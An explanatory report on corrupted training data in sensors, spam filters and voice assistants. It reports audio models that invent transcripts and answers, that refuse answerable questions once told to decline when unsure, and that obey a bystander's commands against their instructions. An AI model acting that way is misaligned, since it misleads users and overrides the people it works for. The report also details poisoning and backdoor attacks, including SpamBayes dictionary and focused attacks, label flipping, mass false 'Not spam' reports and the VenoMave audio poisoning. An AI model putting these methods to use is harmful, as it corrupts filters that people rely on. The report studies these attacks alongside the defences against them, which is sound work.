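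Mistaking ageing for an attack does harm that the table doesn't show. An engineer who knows a sensor's offset can subtract it, so throwing the readings away wastes usable data. If the oldest sensors are all in remote villages, discarding their readings also leaves the model with almost no examples from those places. In the company with 1,000 sensors, treating every abrupt change as an attack would put staff under suspicion over 30 broken devices to catch two cases of tampering, and technicians who expect to be accused may stop reporting faults.

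Fake drift wastes effort even when someone recognises it. Korycki and Krawczyk note that systems with few labels often send the most unfamiliar examples to experts for labelling. An attacker's fabricated examples look unfamiliar, so the experts spend their limited time on them.

### Acting before the cause is known

Some decisions are the same whether a sensor has aged or been tampered with. When a trusted second sensor reads 5.0 bar and the first reads 5.5, the company should stop relying on the first. It can switch to the second, keep new readings from the first out of training, and go back to an earlier model if the latest one was trained on suspect data. The company can take these steps without accusing anyone, and can reverse them as long as nobody deletes the original readings.

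Engineers can also retrain the model without a diagnosis if they have fresh readings and labels that they have checked independently, and if those readings match what the running model will receive. If an insider is altering both the live and the stored readings, a retrained model may work well for a while but will fail when the insider stops.

The cause matters when the company wants to repair its old data. If a sensor has aged, engineers can estimate the offset from past calibrations and correct the readings month by month. If someone has edited the records, engineers need the originals from a backup and must also check everything else that person could have changed.

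## Bad training data in spam filters

Most bad training data in spam filters comes from people, because strangers write the messages and users or staff label them. Ageing sensors do not affect the data, since email reaches the filter as exact text. The effect of bad data is easiest to follow in SpamBayes, a free filter from the 2000s, because it learns by counting words and anyone can redo its calculations.

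### How SpamBayes scores an email

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out the filter's method. SpamBayes breaks each training email into tokens, which are words and pieces of the header, the technical lines above the text. Each token gets a raw score, which is equivalent to

raw score = a / (a + b)

Here, a is the share of spam emails that contain the token, and b is the share of ham emails that contain it. A token that appears only in ham scores 0, one that appears only in spam scores 1, and one equally common in both scores 0.5.

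A word that has turned up in a single spam email would score 1 on very thin evidence. SpamBayes therefore smooths the score by pulling it towards a starting value x:

smoothed score = (s × x + n × raw score) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets how strongly the starting value x counts. For example, if x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word found only in one spam email scores 0.75, and a word found only in ten spam emails scores 0.95.

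To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores, ignoring those between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them into a message score between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a statistical test of how unlikely such high or low scores would be by chance. Scores up to 0.15 mean ham, scores above 0.9 mean spam, and anything in between is "unsure". Users can change both thresholds. Nelson and colleagues count a legitimate email marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user still has to look for it.

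Suppose an office trains SpamBayes on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails. The name of a small supplier, "Hartwell", appears in 10 of the ham emails and none of the spam. The word "meeting" appears in 500 of the ham emails and 50 of the spam. An attacker then sends 100 emails containing both words, and the office trains the filter on them as spam.

| Word | Ham emails with the word | Spam emails with the word, before and after | Raw score before | Raw score after |
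|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartwell | 10 | 0, then 100 | 0 | 0.91 |
| meeting | 500 | 50, then 150 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The attack greatly changes the score for "Hartwell", which was based on only ten emails, but barely changes the score for "meeting". Smoothing does not help much because it limits only scores based on few examples, and the attack emails themselves raise the number of examples from 10 to 110. The smoothed score for "Hartwell" still reaches 0.90.

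This can change how the filter classifies a whole email. Suppose only four words count towards an email's score, two as rare as "Hartwell" and two as common as "meeting". With the smoothing values above, the score rises from 0.003 to 0.69, which moves the email from ham to unsure. With three rare words and one common one, the score rises to 0.91 and the email goes to the spam folder. Legitimate business mail contains many such rare words because it names clients, streets and projects that hardly anyone else writes about.

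### Dictionary and focused attacks

An attacker who wants to spoil rare words first has to know them. Paul Graham, the programmer whose 2002 essay popularised this type of filter, thought the need to know the right words would also protect users from a related trick, in which spammers pad their adverts with innocent words to get past the filter. The most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the jargon of their job, which spammers can't guess.

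In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed earlier tests and concluded that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable". His own attempt supports the view that it was impractical. He flooded a filter with spam containing one random word each, to make every genuine spam word look rarer. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam emails delivered, and the filter also became slightly better at recognising legitimate email.

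He also described a more worrying result from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Nelson and colleagues avoided the guessing problem by filling their basic attack email with all 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. A second version used the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, so it also included slang and common misspellings. They assumed that an organisation retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and the organisation always labelled the attack emails as spam.

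For ordinary mail, the researchers used a collection prepared in 2005 for TREC, a series of research competitions run by NIST. It contains 39,399 legitimate emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and 52,790 spam emails. With 10,000 of these as the training set, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter unusable, as the Usenet version of the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spammer benefits because a user who keeps losing real messages will switch the filter off.

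The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 of the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the 10,000 ordinary emails together. Each attack email was therefore roughly 300 times as long as a normal one, and a simple limit on length would have stopped the attack. SpamBayes was vulnerable because its formula counts how many emails contain a word, regardless of their length, so an attacker could raise the scores of 90,000 words by adding them all to one message.

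Their focused attack needs much shorter emails. To block one particular message, the target, the attacker sends spam containing words that message is likely to include. In tests with a 5,000-email inbox, the researchers sent 300 attack emails (the paper gives this as 16% of the inbox, apparently a slip for 6%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the target's words correctly, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, it misclassified the target 32% of the time.

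Partial guesses work because the words the attacker guesses become much more spammy, while the words they miss become only slightly less so. The researchers used 20 target emails, so the percentages are rough, but an attacker clearly does not need to have read the message in advance.

Both attacks date from 2008 and target one family of filters. Nelson and colleagues expected related filters such as Bogofilter to be vulnerable too, and noted that SpamAssassin's learned component was only one part of a broader system. They also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which caught every dictionary-attack email but could not identify focused-attack emails.

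### What control of the labels would add

Nelson and colleagues illustrate the focused attack with a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving rival bids. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rivals' names, products and employees. After retraining on these messages, the customer's filter counts those words as evidence of spam.

This contractor is an outsider who has to guess what a rival will write. If the contractor instead bribed someone in the customer's IT department who can edit the labels, that person could relabel the rival's genuine emails and would not need any attack emails.

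If the rival is Hartwell, whose name appears in 10 ham emails and no spam, marking nine of the ten as spam raises the raw score of "Hartwell" from 0 to 0.90. The outsider needed about a hundred emails to do the same. Each relabelled email removes a ham example as well as adding a spam one. The insider also poisons every other feature of the rival's mail, including the real sender address, the signature and the layout, without guessing any of them.

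The change affects nine labels out of 10,000. A test set of 1,000 similar emails would contain about one message from Hartwell, so the filter's measured accuracy would barely change. The plan has two weaknesses. It needs earlier emails from the rival, and a record of label changes would show which account was responsible.

An insider could also let spam through the filter. Nelson and colleagues note that attack emails labelled as ham might be more powerful than the ones they tested. Suppose a spammer's web address appears in 40 spam emails and no ham in the same training set. Relabelling 36 of those emails as ham would cut the address's raw score from 1 to 0.10.

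In some filters, no person labels the training emails. The security company Kaspersky runs a neural network that holds back suspicious emails for a second scan, and it trains this network on the verdicts of its wider anti-spam system. An outsider can therefore get an email labelled "spam" by sending one that the wider system is sure to block.

For Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, Kaspersky's researchers simulated an attack with the same aim as the contractor's. They added imitations of one company's mail to the training data, labelled as spam. Once the imitations exceeded 5% of the data, the network became strongly biased towards quarantining the company's real mail. In a training set of 100 million emails, that would mean more than 5 million fakes, which the researchers thought their monitoring would probably detect. A backdoor version of the attack worked with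 only 0.1% of the training data poisoned.

Precision and recall, the standard measures of a filter's quality, barely changed in any test. The researchers had poisoned the test data in the same proportion as the training data, as would happen in practice if both came from the same stream of mail. Comparing the new and old models' predictions on legitimate mail revealed most of the attacks, but not a backdoor designed to take effect much later.

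### Honest mistakes by users

Users also mislabel email without meaning harm. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) reports that such errors could damage or even break the best filters of the time, including recent TREC winners. Filters modified to tolerate wrong labels worked well when the errors were spread uniformly at random, but labels from real people remained difficult.

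This looks like what theory would predict, because people's errors are not spread evenly. Kolcz and Cormack (2009) found in *Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* that wrong labels cluster in certain kinds of email.

However, Gordon Cormack soon cast doubt on his own earlier result. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) argue that the test labels were at fault. The "real" user labels came from SpamOrHam, a website where volunteers sorted the TREC emails, and 6.7% of those labels were wrong. That is in line with other studies, in which people misclassified 3% to 7% of emails. The best filters, when trained on accurate labels, misclassified less than 0.5% of the TREC emails.

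Labels that are less accurate than a spam filter cannot measure the filter's error rate. Cormack and Kołcz give the example of a filter with a true error of 0.5%, tested against labels of which 6% are wrong. Its measured error can fall anywhere between 5.5% and 6.5%, depending on how often the filter and the labellers get the same emails wrong. A filter with a true error of 1% could have a measured error anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter might appear better.

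They trained 17 filters on one set of volunteers' labels and measured the errors in three ways. Two of the filters used the same learning method, a support vector machine, and differed in one setting, which controls how hard the filter tries to fit every training example:

| Labels used to measure the error | Filter that tries hard to fit every label | Filter that tolerates misfits |
|---|---|---|
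| A second set of volunteers' labels | 9.71% | 6.76% |
| The TREC organisers' labels | 5.99% | 1.82% |
| Labels made by combining the 17 filters' verdicts | 5.37% | 0.85% |

The tolerant filter's measured error falls from 6.76% to 0.85%, although the filter itself stays the same. Judging the filters by their combined verdicts sounds circular, and Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge that the filters might share a kind of "group think", since all of them classify by the text alone. They therefore took the cases where the tolerant filter disagreed with the TREC organisers and compared both with an independent set of volunteers' labels, which matched the filter's verdicts more often than the organisers'. Although more than 6% of its training labels were wrong, the filter had apparently become more accurate than the organisers' expert labels, at least if the right answer is what most volunteers would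 say.

Cormack and Kołcz conclude that filters probably perform about as well with real users' labelling errors as with random ones. They argue that errors in the test labels distorted the 2008 result for the best filter. Their position is better supported, because the 2009 study examined the effect of test-label errors and the 2008 study did not. Label errors can still do harm, and how much depends heavily on the filter's settings. A filter set to fit every label had more than six times the error of the same filter set to tolerate some wrong labels.

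Kolcz and Cormack's finding about clusters is compatible with this, provided that most labels for each kind of email are still correct.

Some disagreements over labels reflect users' preferences rather than mistakes. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) studies messages that one user could reasonably call spam and another ham, such as a shop's weekly offers. If 60% of recipients want the offers and 40% do not, a filter that gives everyone the same verdict is wrong for at least 40% of them, however many labels it has learned from.

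*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) adds a small model of each user's preferences to the shared filter, which caught up to 40% more spam. Personal filtering also limits the effect of false labels on other users, because someone who reports everything as spam mainly affects their own inbox. But each personal model has far fewer examples to learn from, so fewer mistakes can skew it.

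### False reports at Gmail

In Nelson and colleagues' tests, attackers could get their emails labelled only as spam. On a free webmail service, outsiders can also label emails as legitimate by clicking the "Not spam" button.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails in Gmail as legitimate, hoping to shift the boundary that the filter learns. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He worked on Google's defences against abuse, so this is first-hand evidence that the attacks happened. He does not report how far any of them changed the filter.

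Bursztein's main advice on collecting feedback is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or network addresses can supply. Suppose 2,000 fake accounts each click "Not spam" on 500 messages, producing a million false labels. If the service uses at most 20 reports from each account, only 40,000 count, and the spammer would need 50,000 accounts to get back to a million. The cap makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because criminals trade accounts and network addresses on black markets. It also discards some reports from honest people who report a lot of spam.

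Attackers can also misuse the "Report spam" button to harm someone else's legitimate mail, the same aim as the contractor's. Bursztein warns that any feedback mechanism will attract this kind of abuse. He recommends that services check whether reports are authentic and combine them with other signals before penalising anyone.

One way to assess spam reports is to track how reliable each person's reports have been. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes a system that gives each user a level of trust based on their past reports. Cloudmark, which sells spam filtering, describes a working service of this kind that covers some 180 million people. The service models how often each person has agreed or disagreed with others, so that the first few reports from reliable people can identify a new wave of spam.

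An attacker could earn trust by reporting obvious spam correctly for months and then use it for a few false reports. The method also handles gray mail poorly, because someone who honestly reports a newsletter that most people enjoy will lose influence for disagreeing with the majority.

### How current filters use feedback

Gmail still depends on its users' reports, which Kumaran calls "key to this filtering process". They include complaints and signs that a user wants a sender's mail. But the reports feed only part of the system. According to Bursztein, by 2018 Gmail already combined a large linear classifier, a neural network and a system that tracks senders' reputations. A spammer who uses false reports to shift one of these still has to get past the others.

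Google has since added language models. Wen writes that one reviews user-reported spam and also blocks 20% more spam than before. A second supervises the existing defences and, when they flag a risky message, uses hundreds of signals to choose the appropriate protection. Reviewing reports with a model could weaken attacks like those of 2017, because mass clicks need no longer become labels directly. Wen does not explain what happens when the model disagrees with a user, so it is hard to tell how much protection the review gives.

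Language models can also learn from bad data. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 and BERT on three collections of spam. Both models worked well as filters but were susceptible to altered spam emails and to data poisoning. The result shows that using a language model does not in itself protect a filter. However, BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that a company like Google can now use.

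User reports also affect how Gmail treats senders. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* lists the rate of user-reported spam among the requirements for everyone who sends mail to Gmail. Horne (2026) reports in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails* that, since 8 September 2026, verified American political committees have been able to bypass the usual spam filtering if they meet Google's security standards and users mark fewer than 0.3% of their messages as spam, averaged over 14 days.

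Political fundraising is gray mail, and Republicans had complained for years that Gmail's filter treated their appeals worse than Democrats'. The new programme replaces a learned judgement about these emails with a count of complaints. This rule is easy to understand, but it gives individual reports a lot of influence. If a committee emails 100,000 Gmail users every day, 300 people who report every message are enough to reach the limit. They could be annoyed supporters, or opponents who joined the mailing list to complain.

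Unless Google discounts suspicious reports, this comes close to the direct link between feedback and penalty that Bursztein advised against. The penalty is mild, however, because a committee that breaks the rule only has its email sent through the normal filter again.

A spam filter trained on false reports gives its users no warning of its errors. If it has learned to hide Hartwell's bids, the customer finds out only if Hartwell telephones. By contrast, when Gmail's spam checking suffered high failure rates for almost five hours on 24 January 2026, affected users saw a banner notice that their messages had not been scanned, according to Google (2026).

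### When old mail stops resembling new mail

The closest parallel to device ageing in a spam filter is the growing gap between the mail it was trained on and the mail that arrives. Wen lists fake invoices among the most common scams of late 2024. Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 200 of an office's 5,000 old ham emails and 10 of its 5,000 old spam emails, which gives it a raw score of 0.05. After a wave of fake invoices, the word appears in 8% of new spam and still in 4% of ham. Its score on new mail would be 0.67, but a filter trained on the old mail would still use 0.05.

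Every label in the old training set is still correct. The change is partly concept drift, because a message that says "your invoice is attached" is now more likely to be spam, and partly a change in the mix of scams. Spammers cause it on purpose by looking for wording that the current filter lets through, whereas a gas sensor would drift in the same way whatever model used its readings.

Test sets also go out of date, which Kaspersky's researchers raise as a problem with checking every new model against a fixed set of emails. Research collections are especially old. Tang and Li's three collections included emails from Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and a filter can do well on those even if it has never processed a current scam.

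The usual remedy is to retrain on recent mail, which works against some attacks. Graham-Cumming describes experiments by Lowd and Meek in which spammers padded their messages with innocent words. Retraining defeated every version of the attack, even when the new training data contained the padded spam, because the filter learned to associate the padding with spam. The dictionary attack exploits this learned association by padding spam with words that real correspondents use.

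Discarding old mail makes the filter more current but also easier to poison. With the full 10,000 emails, an attacker needs 92 spam messages to push the raw score of "Hartwell" from 0 to 0.9. If the office keeps only the latest fifth of its mail, with 1,000 spam emails, 1,000 ham emails and two mentions of Hartwell, 19 messages are enough.

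## Bad data in voice assistants

Bad data can enter a voice assistant in more ways than it can enter a spam filter, because speech passes through a microphone, which dust and moisture can change, and then through several models in a row.

### How an early fault carries forward

Suppose a user says "Alexa, text Bess that I'm running late" to a speaker whose microphone no longer picks up high frequencies. The hiss of an "s" lies mostly in those frequencies, so "Bess" now sounds like "Beth". The wake-word detector may miss "Alexa", which also contains an "s" sound, and the speaker then does nothing. If the detector does respond, the speech recogniser outputs "text Beth that I'm running late". The later stages work properly with this incorrect text. The interpretation stage identifies a request to send a message and finds Beth in the user's contacts, and the messaging program sends her the message.

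If a voice assistant mishears a name as "Beth" and the user has no contact called Beth, the contact list can stop the error. Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) explains that Siri may check an uncommon name against the user's contacts. A later stage can correct an earlier error in this way when it has information that the recording lacks.

Errors can also carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a telephone agent that mishears a customer's name because of background noise and an unfamiliar accent. The identity check fails, so the customer spells out the name. The agent then has to correctly hear the letters despite the same noise and combine them with what it heard before.

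Developers usually measure recognition by word error rate (WER), which counts the fewest word changes that separate the machine's transcript from the correct one:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words replaced, D the number left out and I the number added. N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Without the wake word, the request "Text Bess that I'm running late" has six words:

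| Machine's transcript | Replaced | Left out | Added | Word error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Beth that I'm running late | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% | Wrong person gets the message |
| Text Bess I'm running late | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% | Harmless |
| Text Bess that I am running late | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/6 = 33% | Harmless |

Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so a lower rate does not guarantee fewer wrong actions. A transcript that causes a message to go to the wrong person can score better than one that only writes "I'm" as "I am".

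### How microphones change

Most phones and smart speakers use MEMS microphones, tiny chips in which sound enters through a small hole and moves a thin diaphragm close to a perforated plate. In a dust test, Gore (2021), which sells protective vents for microphones, examined a chip whose plate had holes 8 thousandths of a millimetre wide. More than 75% of the test dust was finer than that, so particles probably got into the gap between the plate and the diaphragm. Dust that builds up on a diaphragm can restrict its movement.

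GRAS's *Can dust/dirt affect my measurement microphones?*, a manufacturer's advice page, describes how dirt affects larger microphones. A clogged grid changes the frequency response, which is how strongly the microphone picks up each pitch. Dust on the diaphragm changes its sensitivity by adding weight, and dirty contacts add noise or block the signal completely.

Moisture mainly affects electret microphones, an older type with a plastic diaphragm. According to the Canadian Audiologist, a journal for hearing specialists, the diaphragm absorbs water in hot, humid weather, which changes its sensitivity. Devices that use several microphones to pick out sound from one direction then work less well, because the microphones must match. Many smart speakers use the same principle, so one blocked microphone port could spoil more than one channel of sound.

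Software can compensate for lost sensitivity by turning up the volume, but this also amplifies the microphone's own electrical noise. Engineers express the ratio of speech to noise in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀(speech amplitude / noise amplitude). If dust halves the speech signal and the electrical noise stays the same, the ratio falls by 6 decibels, and amplification cannot restore it. The loss matters less in a loud kitchen, because the dust halves the kitchen noise too. Missing high frequencies are harder to correct, since the software may have nothing to amplify.

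Ordinary ageing may do little harm, however. Djurek, Grubesa and colleagues aged some microphones artificially in a climate chamber and left others outdoors on a busy street (*Comparison of New and Fast-Aged MEMS Microphones*, 2022). Both groups lost a negligible amount of sensitivity compared with new microphones. The researchers measured acoustic properties, not speech recognition, and a microphone's response to some pitches can change even when its overall sensitivity does not.

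### Recognition with an unfamiliar microphone

No published study seems to have followed microphones as they age and measured how well an assistant recognises speech through them. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of different microphones, since switching microphones, like ageing, changes the signal but not the words.

In *Mic2Mic*, Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues (2020) re-recorded a standard set of English speech on three cheap microphones at once. A recogniser's word error rate was 6.5% on the original files and 23.5%, 26.1% and 41.1% on the new recordings. Re-recording probably caused some of the increase, but it cannot explain the differences between the microphones.

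In a larger comparison, Mathur, Kawsar and colleagues (2020), in *Libri-Adapt*, played 100 hours of audiobook speech to six microphones and trained a separate copy of one recogniser on each set of recordings. They then tested every copy on every microphone:

| Microphone used for training | WER on the same microphone | WER on Matrix Voice | Highest WER on any other microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shure MV5 | 10.2% | 25.0% | 16.2% |
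| PlayStation Eye | 11.4% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| USB microphone | 11.4% | 20.6% | 14.5% |
| Nexus 6 phone | 12.3% | 26.2% | 16.5% |
| ReSpeaker | 12.7% | 28.0% | 14.4% |
| Matrix Voice | 13.1% | 13.1% | 16.1% |

All the other models did badly on Matrix Voice, but the model trained on Matrix Voice did reasonably well everywhere. The *Mic2Mic* recordings show that Matrix Voice captures little sound at high frequencies, which may explain the difference. A model trained on muffled speech probably learns to recognise words without those frequencies, while one trained on clear speech relies on them. If ageing muffles a microphone, an assistant trained on new devices and used on old ones has the same problem as the models that did badly on Matrix Voice.

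These differences probably exaggerate the effect of age, since they also reflect each product's design and built-in audio processing. Other conditions mattered just as much in *Libri-Adapt*. Adding rain noise raised one model's error rate from 11.7% to 30.3%, and switching from American to computer-generated Indian English raised another's from 11.4% to 29.5%.

Training on several microphones helps only partly. In *Mic2Mic*'s test of keyword spotting, the recognition of single words such as "stop", accuracy still dropped by 10% when a model trained on two kinds of microphone was tested on a third. The researchers therefore built a program that makes one microphone's recordings sound like another's. A model trained on Matrix Voice recordings was 78.8% accurate on that microphone but only 66.4% on ReSpeaker, and the program raised accuracy on ReSpeaker to 75.5%. It learned the conversion from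 15 minutes of unlabelled audio. If a microphone kept changing, the program would presumably need to relearn the conversion from time to time.

An ageing voice can cause the same errors as an ageing microphone. As people grow old, their speech may become slower and their voices less steady, and an assistant trained mostly on younger adults may make more mistakes. Replacing the device does not help, because the microphone records the voice accurately. The builder needs to train the assistant on recordings of older speakers. The user can check whether the microphone is at fault by trying a new device of the same model. If the errors continue, the old microphone was probably not the cause.

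### Who records and transcribes the speech

Volunteers supply much of the public speech data, but some research teams pay for theirs. For *Speech-MASSIVE* (2024), researchers hired native speakers through an online platform, at £9 an hour, to read sentences aloud. Other workers then checked the recordings against the text. The researchers hid four clips from another dataset in each batch and kept a checker's verdicts only if the checker judged all four correctly. Checkers rejected some clips that were accurate readings of ungrammatical sentences.

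Companies that run assistants also use their customers' recordings. In April 2019 Bloomberg revealed that thousands of people were listening to Alexa users for Amazon. According to Privacy International's summary, *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*, the workers transcribed and annotated recordings, which Amazon then fed back into the software. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Amazon listens in to Alexa recordings to "improve the customer experience"* adds that, according to two of the workers, one person could review up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour day. At about 32 seconds per clip, they had little time to work out a mumbled name, although they shared difficult files in chat rooms.

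Apple said that its reviewers examined less than 0.2% of Siri requests, and Google's *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* gives a similar figure, around 0.2%, for Google's reviewers. Google published that statement because one of its reviewers had leaked confidential Dutch recordings. In a Bloomberg report on a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, Day writes that some 30,000 Amazon employees could listen to Alexa recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business reason to.

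These disclosures show that many people had access to the data, but they are not evidence that anyone altered it. People who were allowed to play a clip were not necessarily allowed to edit its transcript.

Apple and Google paused human review and later limited it to users who had agreed to it. Apple also stopped keeping audio by default, but continued to use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri. This protects users' privacy but lowers data quality somewhat, because once the audio is gone, nobody can check whether a transcript should read "Bess" or "Beth".

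### What the votes at Common Voice miss

Common Voice is a public collection of speech started by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Common Voice* that volunteers read sentences from a screen, and others listen and vote on whether each recording matches its text. Up to three people hear each clip. A clip is accepted after two votes in favour and rejected after two against, and only accepted clips enter the official training and test sets.

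The rule is good at catching misread words. If each listener independently misses a wrong word 10% of the time, there is a 2.8% chance that two of them miss it and the clip is accepted. But listeners judge one clip at a time, so they cannot notice faults in the collection as a whole.

Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, found many faults in version 17 of Common Voice. All the Zulu recordings came from one speaker. In 35 languages, half of the clips lasted less than four seconds, and a model trained on these may fail on longer speech. Only about 10 of the 21 hours of Taiwanese Southern Min audio were speech, and the rest was mostly silence before and after very short phrases.

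Spelling caused a less obvious problem. Norwegian has two written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, and the Common Voice collection labelled Nynorsk also contained Bokmål and mixed sentences. A listener can correctly approve a recording in either. Lau and colleagues give an eight-word sentence in which four words differ between the two standards, so an otherwise perfect transcript in the wrong one would have a word error rate of 50%. A recogniser trained on Bokmål had a word error rate of 23.8% on a mostly Bokmål test set and 49.1% on the Common Voice test set. Most of the replaced words the researchers inspected differed only in spelling.

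Many clips never receive enough votes. *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that volunteers had checked only 14% of the dataset. In a random sample of 720 clips, 4.4% were muffled and 0.7% contained no speech. The sample included both accepted and rejected clips, so these figures do not measure how many faulty clips volunteers accepted.

### Poisoned recordings

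In *VenoMave*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) showed that someone can poison speech data without changing any transcripts. They slightly altered the sound of some training clips so that a recogniser trained on them would mistake one particular recording of a word for another word, such as "eight" for "nine".

An attack on a dataset of spoken digits succeeded 86.7% of the time after altering an average of 25 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the total. On Speech Commands, a larger set of single words that researchers use for keyword spotting, altering 117 seconds (0.14%) gave a success rate of 80%. In simulations of playing the target recording aloud in a room, the digit attack worked up to 73.3% of the time.

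Human listeners wrote down the original words for more than 85% of the altered clips. Volunteers who vote on clips, like those at Common Voice, would therefore probably accept most of them, because the words match the text. Relabelling "eight" as "nine" would be a much easier way to poison the data, but any attentive listener would notice.

The attack in *VenoMave* changes the result for only one chosen recording, and the researchers tested it on small vocabularies with a type of recogniser that was common in 2020. The percentages may not carry over to a modern assistant trained on far more speech, especially since Souly and colleagues found that, in language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. *VenoMave* is therefore weak evidence about how easily someone could poison a commercial assistant today, though it is good evidence that checking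 transcripts is not enough.

### Assistants built on large language models

Many newer assistants pass the transcript to a large language model, while others send the audio directly to a model that processes both sound and text. Such models are good at correcting errors when the rest of the sentence shows what the user meant. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, replaced words in written questions with others that sound the same, as a speech recogniser might. With at most three replacements per question, five language models lost only 0.4% of their accuracy. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) also found that AI agents can often use common sense to correct faulty instructions.

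Missing words are harder to recover. Hu and colleagues also simulated dictation software that shortens a request before sending it. Accuracy fell by about 15% even on the shortened questions that a judging model classified as keeping their meaning.

Context also does little to correct misheard names, numbers and addresses. A language model can work out that "the whether in Austin" means "the weather in Austin", but if "Austin" is misheard as "Boston", the request still makes sense. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted written requests into synthetic speech and examined cases where a model had acted correctly on the text but not on the audio. For the three models they analysed, the most common fault was choosing the right action but filling in a wrong detail, which accounted for between 39.5% and 57.2% of these failures.

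Keeping a separate transcription step made little difference in the same study. Compared with processing the audio directly, it raised one model's score by 0.9 points and lowered the other two by 0.4 and 1.5. Moderate background noise also had little effect on the one model the researchers tested with it.

Ray and colleagues tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between late 2025 and early 2026, on 278 customer-service tasks. With clear audio, the agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks, compared with 85% for a strong model working in text. Noise, varied accents and interruptions reduced this to between 26% and 38%. Poor audio therefore explains less than half of the gap between voice and text. Accents reduced completion the most overall, though they barely affected Google's agent. Longer conversations also gave worse results.

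A model that cannot make out a request should ask the user to repeat it, but many do not. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports that many audio models produced fluent, specific transcripts when given a recording with no intelligible speech. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5% of the spoken questions it had no basis for answering. Instructing it to decline when unsure cut this to 17.5%, but the model then also refused 61.7% of the questions it could have answered.

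In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) asked the same model, Qwen2-Audio, to predict its own transcription errors. It did this poorly, usually rating its transcription as reliable even for badly degraded recordings. However, the part of the model that first processes the sound contained useful information about reliability. The researchers trained a small add-on to use that information to sort recordings into four levels of expected error. The add-on scored 81% on familiar kinds of audio and 78% on new ones, compared with 71% and 66% for the best alternatives. An assistant could use this prediction to decide when to ask "Did you say Bess or Beth?" before sending anything. Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024, so newer models may judge their own errors better.

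A clear recording can also lead to a wrong action if the command comes from the wrong person. Older assistants often have separate programs that check for the wake word or for who is speaking. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) tested six audio models without such checks. In each test, a user spoke first, and then a different voice gave a command from farther away. The models had instructions to stay silent in this situation, but the best did so only 14% of the time. After the researchers trained one model on examples of the problem, it ignored 91.3% of the second speaker's commands and still obeyed all of the nearby user's. The training and test recordings used the same set of synthetic voices, so the model may do worse with real bystanders.

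Fluent transcription errors also make bad training data harder to spot. A reviewer can tell that "watt is the whether in men lo park" is wrong without hearing the recording, but a fluent request that the user never made looks like a correct transcript.

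## Access controls and records of where data came from

In the example of the two water pipes, an ageing sensor and an insider's program produced identical records, so nobody could tell from the data which was the cause. A company can avoid some of these cases by limiting who can write data and recording its provenance, meaning where it came from and who or what has changed it since. Each control supports only one narrow claim, which is easy to mistake for a broader one.

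### From the sensor to the database

A server that receives a reading needs to know which device sent it. Engineers can give each sensor a pair of linked numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the sensor, and the company keeps the matching public key in a register. When the sensor connects, the server sends it a random number, the sensor computes an answer with its private key, and the server checks the answer with the public key. A correct answer shows that the sender holds the private key issued to that sensor. An employee without the key can't connect a laptop and submit invented readings under the sensor's name, but they can still move the sensor to a different pipe, where it would continue to pass the check.

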